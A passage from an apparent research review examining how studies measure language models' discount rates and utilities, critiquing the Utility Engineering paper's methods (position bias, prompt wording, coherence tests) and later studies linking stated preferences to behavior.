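Irrelevant details have much less influence, at least on newer models. Fish and colleagues gave the user 36 different names in tests of six models. The choice of model accounted for 97.9% of the variation in the implied interest rate, and the names had no significant effect. A model's discount rate can therefore be stable for one kind of question and still differ between tasks.

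### Why the studies disagree

The purpose of the question probably explains much of the difference. In *EconEvals*, the models choose for a user and give reasons, and their overall rates lie between 3.8% and 11.4% a year. Those are plausible returns on savings or investments, so the models may be working out what the user could earn elsewhere rather than expressing an attitude to waiting. Ross and colleagues found that GPT-4 made different choices about risk when it played a person of a given age than when it advised one, but they did not run that comparison for delay.

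The offers also limit which discount rates an experiment can detect. In the list of 20-cent choices, one pair is 19 cents now or 20 cents in four weeks. Waiting earns about 5% over the four weeks, which compounds to roughly 95% a year, so a model that discounts at 5% a year and one that discounts at 50% would both wait and be assigned the same discount factor. *EconEvals* can't distinguish between high rates, because its largest one-year offer is $120 later instead of $100 now. By extrapolation, even the most patient models on the Kirby questionnaire would want $160, so they would refuse every offer.

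In *EconEvals*, newer models choose more consistently, but they are not uniformly more patient. Anthropic's overall rate falls from 11.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 5.3% for Claude 4.5 Opus, while Google's rises from 5.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 11.3% for Gemini 3 Pro Preview. Two studies can therefore get different results because they tested models from different developers, as easily as because they used different designs.

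*EconEvals* covers newer models than the experiment by Mazeika and colleagues, but it is not a replication. It offers $100 instead of $1,000, tests four delays, and includes no model released in 2026. Its rates are evidence against hyperbolic discounting in GPT-4o's advice to a user when rates of return are modest. They do not show whether GPT-4o, or a current model, would still discount hyperbolically if asked the original questions, in which later payments were up to 30 times the immediate sum.

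## Do forced choices show what a model values?

Most critics of *Utility Engineering* have attacked its exchange rates between human lives and paid little attention to its discount curves. But each indifference point on a discount curve is also an exchange rate. If M(12) = 1.6, then $1,600 in a year trades for $1,000 now, just as the paper's other figures give the number of American lives that trade for one Japanese life. The critics did not extend their arguments to discounting, so the points below about the discount curve are inferences, and some of the objections are weaker when applied to it.

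### From a fitted rate to a claim about conduct

One critic argued that readers will take the paper's rate of about 10 American lives to one Japanese life as a prediction of how the model will act. They might expect GPT-4o to sacrifice nearly ten Americans for one Japanese person when advising on a military conflict, or to tolerate ten times as many deaths among American workers when running a company. Researchers could simulate such situations, but the paper does not, and the critic thought its results were very weak evidence of how a model would act in them.

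The exchange rate is also several steps away from the model's answers. The researchers fit a utility to each outcome, such as saving N people from a given country, and then fit a curve U = a·ln(N) + b for each country. If two countries have the same a, the number of American lives equal to one Japanese life is

exp( (b_Japan − b_US) / a )

With a = 1, a utility gap of 2.3 gives a rate of 10 to 1, and half that gap gives about 3 to 1. Modest changes in the fitted utilities therefore change the rate a lot.

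Mazeika, the paper's first author, replied that the questions were about saving people with a terminal illness and that several phrasings gave very similar results. The logarithmic curves also fit well, and the researchers dropped the cases where they didn't. This is a good defense of the measurement, but the critic mainly doubted whether even an accurate measurement predicts what a model would do. Mazeika also argued that hypothetical values matter in themselves, since most people would be worried by someone who said they hated a country's people, even without evidence that the person would harm them. That is a reason to take the direction of a preference seriously, but it doesn't show that the figure of 10 applies outside the questionnaire.

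The discount curve avoids part of this problem because the researchers read M(n) directly from choices between sums of money, without an intermediate logarithmic curve. But the discount curve still describes answers about a hypothetical $1,000, and it may not predict how a model would plan a pension. GPT-4o's hyperbolic curve did not clearly reappear in *EconEvals*, where the model chose on behalf of a user.

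### Hearing news or making a choice

The paper's standard prompt describes the options as observations about the world. A critic who reran the released code argued that a model may therefore interpret the prompt as asking which news it would rather hear. In one test, GPT-4o mini chose between saving a Muslim stranger from terminal illness and receiving $30. It took the money 68% of the time when saving the stranger was option A, but almost always saved the stranger when the money was option A. Its explanation for taking the money cited the cash's tangible benefit but did not mention that the stranger would die as a result.

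The distinction matters because news also carries information about the rest of the world. The critic gave the example of a malaria patient's recovery. In Nigeria, where malaria is common, this is simply good news, but in the United States it is more ambiguous because it may indicate an outbreak. Someone could therefore prefer the Nigerian news without valuing Nigerian lives more.

To rule out this reading, the critic rewrote each option to include what would be lost. For example, one option would save 600 Christians while 500 Muslims die, and the other would do the reverse. With this wording, GPT-4o mini chose the life over the $30 more than 99.9% of the time, whichever option came first. GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o also showed much weaker preferences between religions and nationalities.

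Mazeika disputed the $30 example after finding that the model chose the life more than 95% of the time. The critic tried again and got inconsistent results from the same prompt. In some runs the model chose the money about 60% of the time, and in others it chose the life about 90% of the time. They did not resolve the discrepancy, but it matters little for the exchange rates because sums of money ranked near the bottom in the full experiment.

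The effect of the rewording is more important, and the discussion did not resolve that either. Mazeika said the prompt was meant to compare states of the world implied by news, and agreed that the paper should have been clearer about whether one option excluded the other. Mazeika also argued that terminal illness, unlike malaria, occurs everywhere and so carries no extra information, and that the phrase "who would otherwise die" made the options exclusive. The critic asked whether the published results used that phrase and, if so, why the rewording had changed the rates so much. Mazeika answered neither question but conceded that models have no single utility function across contexts, and reported that exchange rates move much closer to 1 when models reason before answering.

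A choice between $1,000 now and a larger sum later is less likely to be misread this way, since most readers would assume they can't have both. However, the critic's results suggest that wording affects the size of preferences more than their order, and a discount curve depends on their size. If a new wording multiplied every premium for waiting by the same factor c, the indifference points would change from 1 + kn to 1 + ckn. The curve would still be a hyperbola, but the model would look more or less patient. If the factor varied with the delay, the shape could change too. Researchers could check this by offering a choice between "$1,000 now and nothing in 12 months" and "nothing now and $1,600 in 12 months."

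### When the answer is always "A"

When the choice between two options is close, GPT-4o tends to answer "A" regardless of which option has that label, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly favors "B". Mazeika and colleagues interpret such answers as indifference. To support this, they show that the fitted utilities predict held-out choices markedly better when answers are averaged over both orders of the options. They also find that this order effect is less common in larger models.

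Averaging over both orders is justified because it improves predictions, but that doesn't show that the model is indifferent. A model might slightly prefer a car to $3,000 but have a stronger tendency to answer "A". It would then answer "A" in both orders, and averaging would make it look indifferent.

Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, asked 20 models to choose between questions to answer, and estimated position bias separately from preferences. Six models had a position bias strong enough that they would choose the option in their favored position at least 76% of the time when the options were equally attractive.

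In a discounting experiment, position bias makes the indifference point less precise. Suppose a model is offered $1,000 now or a larger sum later, with the options shown in both orders. It takes the $1,000 in both orders when the later sum is below $1,200, takes the later sum in both orders when it is above $2,000, and answers "A" in both orders when it is in between. A logistic fit might put the indifference point near $1,600, but any value from $1,200 to $2,000 would fit the answers, so the discount factor could be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.83.

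A fixed order would be worse, because the bias would no longer cancel out. The researchers describe using both orders for their preference questions in general, but they don't mention doing so in the discounting experiment. For example, an exponential chooser with r = 0.02 per month might always see "$1,000 now" as option A, and its bias toward "A" might raise every indifference point by 0.3. If its discount factors were measured every six months up to 60 months, they would on average be about 0.02 away from the best-fitting hyperbola and about 0.05 away from the best-fitting exponential, so the bias would look like hyperbolic discounting.

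The paper also tests whether superficial changes to the questions affect the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. The researchers translated the questions into six other languages, added typos, rephrased the request, replaced "A" and "B" with labels such as "Red" and "Blue", and put the questions after long software-engineering logs. The utilities correlated strongly across these versions, so they are unlikely to depend on one particular prompt.

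But correlation doesn't measure differences in scale. If a model's indifference points for a delay of n months were 1 + 0.05n in English and 1 + 0.1n in French, they would correlate perfectly, but its discount factor at 12 months would be 0.63 in English and 0.45 in French. The paper reports these checks for its general utilities, not for the discount curves. The rephrasings also don't state what the model would give up with each choice, so they don't contradict the critic's results.

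Assigning a role changes the answers much more. When a model answered as different politicians, its utilities as Bernie Sanders correlated at 0.98 with its utilities as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, but at only 0.13 with its utilities as Donald Trump. A discount curve measured without a role therefore describes only the model's default persona.

### Harder tests of coherence

The paper's term for its main method is stated preference, because the model names the outcome it prefers and the choice has no consequences. Wang and colleagues gave the choice consequences by requiring models to carry out the task they picked. In one experiment, each model chose one question from each of 900 pairs and answered it. Most of the questions came from the website Quora. In another experiment, each model chose between professional tasks and started work on the one it picked.

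Their results support the paper's link between capability and coherence, though not equally in both experiments. For the Quora-style questions, preference cycles became rarer as models scored higher on an index of intelligence (r = −0.67). Without the six models that had a strong position bias, the correlation was −0.60. For the professional tasks, the correlation without the strongly biased models was only −0.25, which is not statistically different from zero. Wang and colleagues prefer the unfiltered results because a model whose choices form cycles is incoherent whatever the cause.

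If position bias distorts the discount curves of weaker models most, some of the improvement in the hyperbolic fit could come from the bias fading as capability rises. That alone would not explain why the exponential fit didn't improve as well.

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) found much less coherence using outcomes from the earlier paper. They turned 100 of these outcomes into seven-step ladders, with three less desirable versions below the original and three more desirable versions above it. They then compared every step with the same 30 statements, asking each question 20 times. A coherent model should choose a higher step over a given statement at least as often as it chooses a lower step over that statement.

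Across 16 model configurations, only 59.5% of the ladder comparisons met this standard on average. The models could rank the steps themselves, choosing the higher one about 97% of the time when comparing two directly. Coherence did not rise steadily with capability. With reasoning turned off, the score was 25.3% for GPT-5.4 Nano, 54.1% for GPT-5.4 Mini and 41.3% for the full GPT-5.4. Turning reasoning on raised these scores to 58.2%, 74.3% and 58.6%, but lowered GLM-4.5's score.

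This is good evidence that a fitted utility function can hide local contradictions, but the score is an imperfect measure of coherence. A ladder fails if the model chooses a higher step even one time fewer out of 20 than a lower step, so a curve that rises overall can still fail. A completely flat curve passes. This may have raised Claude Opus 4.6's score, the highest of any model, because its average curves were nearly flat. Differences in score between models therefore partly reflect how strongly they respond to the changes.

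The logistic fit in the discounting experiment assumes the same kind of order and would smooth out any dips. Money is probably easier to order than the outcomes on the ladders, which vary in quality as well as amount. But the critic who reran the code found that the fitted utilities sometimes ranked $600,000 above $800,000. Mazeika explained that the researchers had compared only some of the pairs, and that comparing all of them often put the sums in the right order. The discounting experiment avoids that problem by comparing every later sum directly with $1,000 now.

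Another test of coherence is whether a model gives the same answer to different questions about the same preference. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, gave six models a description of a user and asked how much that user would pay for flights, apartments and hotel rooms. Suppose a model answers that the user would pay up to $420 for a flight that costs $350, and up to $400 for another that costs $300. The user would gain $70 from the first and $100 from the second, so the price of the second could rise by $30 before the user became indifferent between them. If the model gives a different figure when asked directly for this increase, its answers don't fit a single set of values.

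Five of the six models failed this kind of test in all nine groups of questions, and the sixth failed in four. Even with the best-fitting values, the typical error was 2% to 6% of the price for flights and apartments and 19% to 45% for hotels. These results suggest that a discount curve could look different if researchers asked models to name the later sum themselves. They don't directly contradict the paper, because the models were estimating a user's preferences and gave amounts instead of choosing between options.

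Ford and colleagues also compared direct estimates with estimates built up in steps. A similar test could help show whether a model's hyperbolic discounting reflects a preference or a habit of calculating simple interest. The table shows the sums that three hypothetical choosers would require.

| Chooser | In 12 months, instead of $1,000 now | In 24 months, instead of $1,600 in 12 months | In 24 months, instead of $1,000 now |
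|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperbolic preference, k = 0.05 | $1,600 | $2,200 | $2,200 |
| Exponential preference, r ≈ 0.039 | $1,600 | $2,560 | $2,560 |
| Simple interest of 5% a month on the earlier sum | $1,600 | $2,560 | $2,200 |

The first and third choosers give the same answers whenever the earlier payment is immediate, as it always is in the paper's experiment. Distinguishing them requires a question in which both payments are delayed.

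### From preferences to behavior

Even perfectly coherent answers might have no effect on anything else a model does. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this on seven models. They first fitted utilities to the models' choices, using the same statistical method as the paper, and the utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. They promised in the prompt that if the entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome the model had ranked either high or low.

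A panel of three language models compared the entries without seeing the promises. Entries written for a high-ranked outcome won 51.2% of the time, indistinguishable from chance. The win rate didn't improve when the difference in utility was larger or when the models could reason before writing essays. But the models could write better when told to, as entries written with an explicit instruction to make an effort won 76.8% of the time against entries written without one. The models didn't ignore the sponsor either, since a promise to fund something harmful lowered the quality of their work.

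This is strong evidence that the fitted utilities don't work as incentives for better writing, at least in these models. They could still influence behavior, since a preference could affect which task a model chooses without affecting how well it does the task. For discounting, the evidence suggests that a model might choose $1,600 in a year over $1,000 now without working any harder for the larger payment.

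*Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) inferred preferences from decisions instead. Four models had to diagnose an illness, rule it out or defer the decision, and separately estimate the probability that the patient was ill. The researchers used these answers to calculate how bad each model seemed to consider a missed illness, a false alarm and a deferral. For example, if deferring is not an option, someone who considers a missed illness four times as bad as a false alarm should diagnose the illness whenever its probability exceeds 20%.

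The inferred costs matched 61% to 82% of the models' decisions, while the costs the models reported when asked matched only 24% to 60%. The comparison favors the inferred costs because the researchers chose them to fit those decisions. Still, the low match for the reported costs suggests that models often describe their own priorities poorly. The inferred costs also changed with the prompt. When it included a probability of illness, the models deferred less, as if deferring had become more costly.

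The paper's discounting questions fall between these two methods, since the model makes a choice but never receives the money. Wang and colleagues made models experience the consequences of their choices, which isn't practical when the payment is five years away. Yamin and colleagues' approach would be easier to adapt. Researchers could give a model a maintenance budget, let it choose between paying for a repair now and paying for a more expensive one later, and infer its discount rate from those decisions. Stating an interest rate in some of the prompts would help show whether the model was weighing the delay itself or what the money could earn in the meantime.
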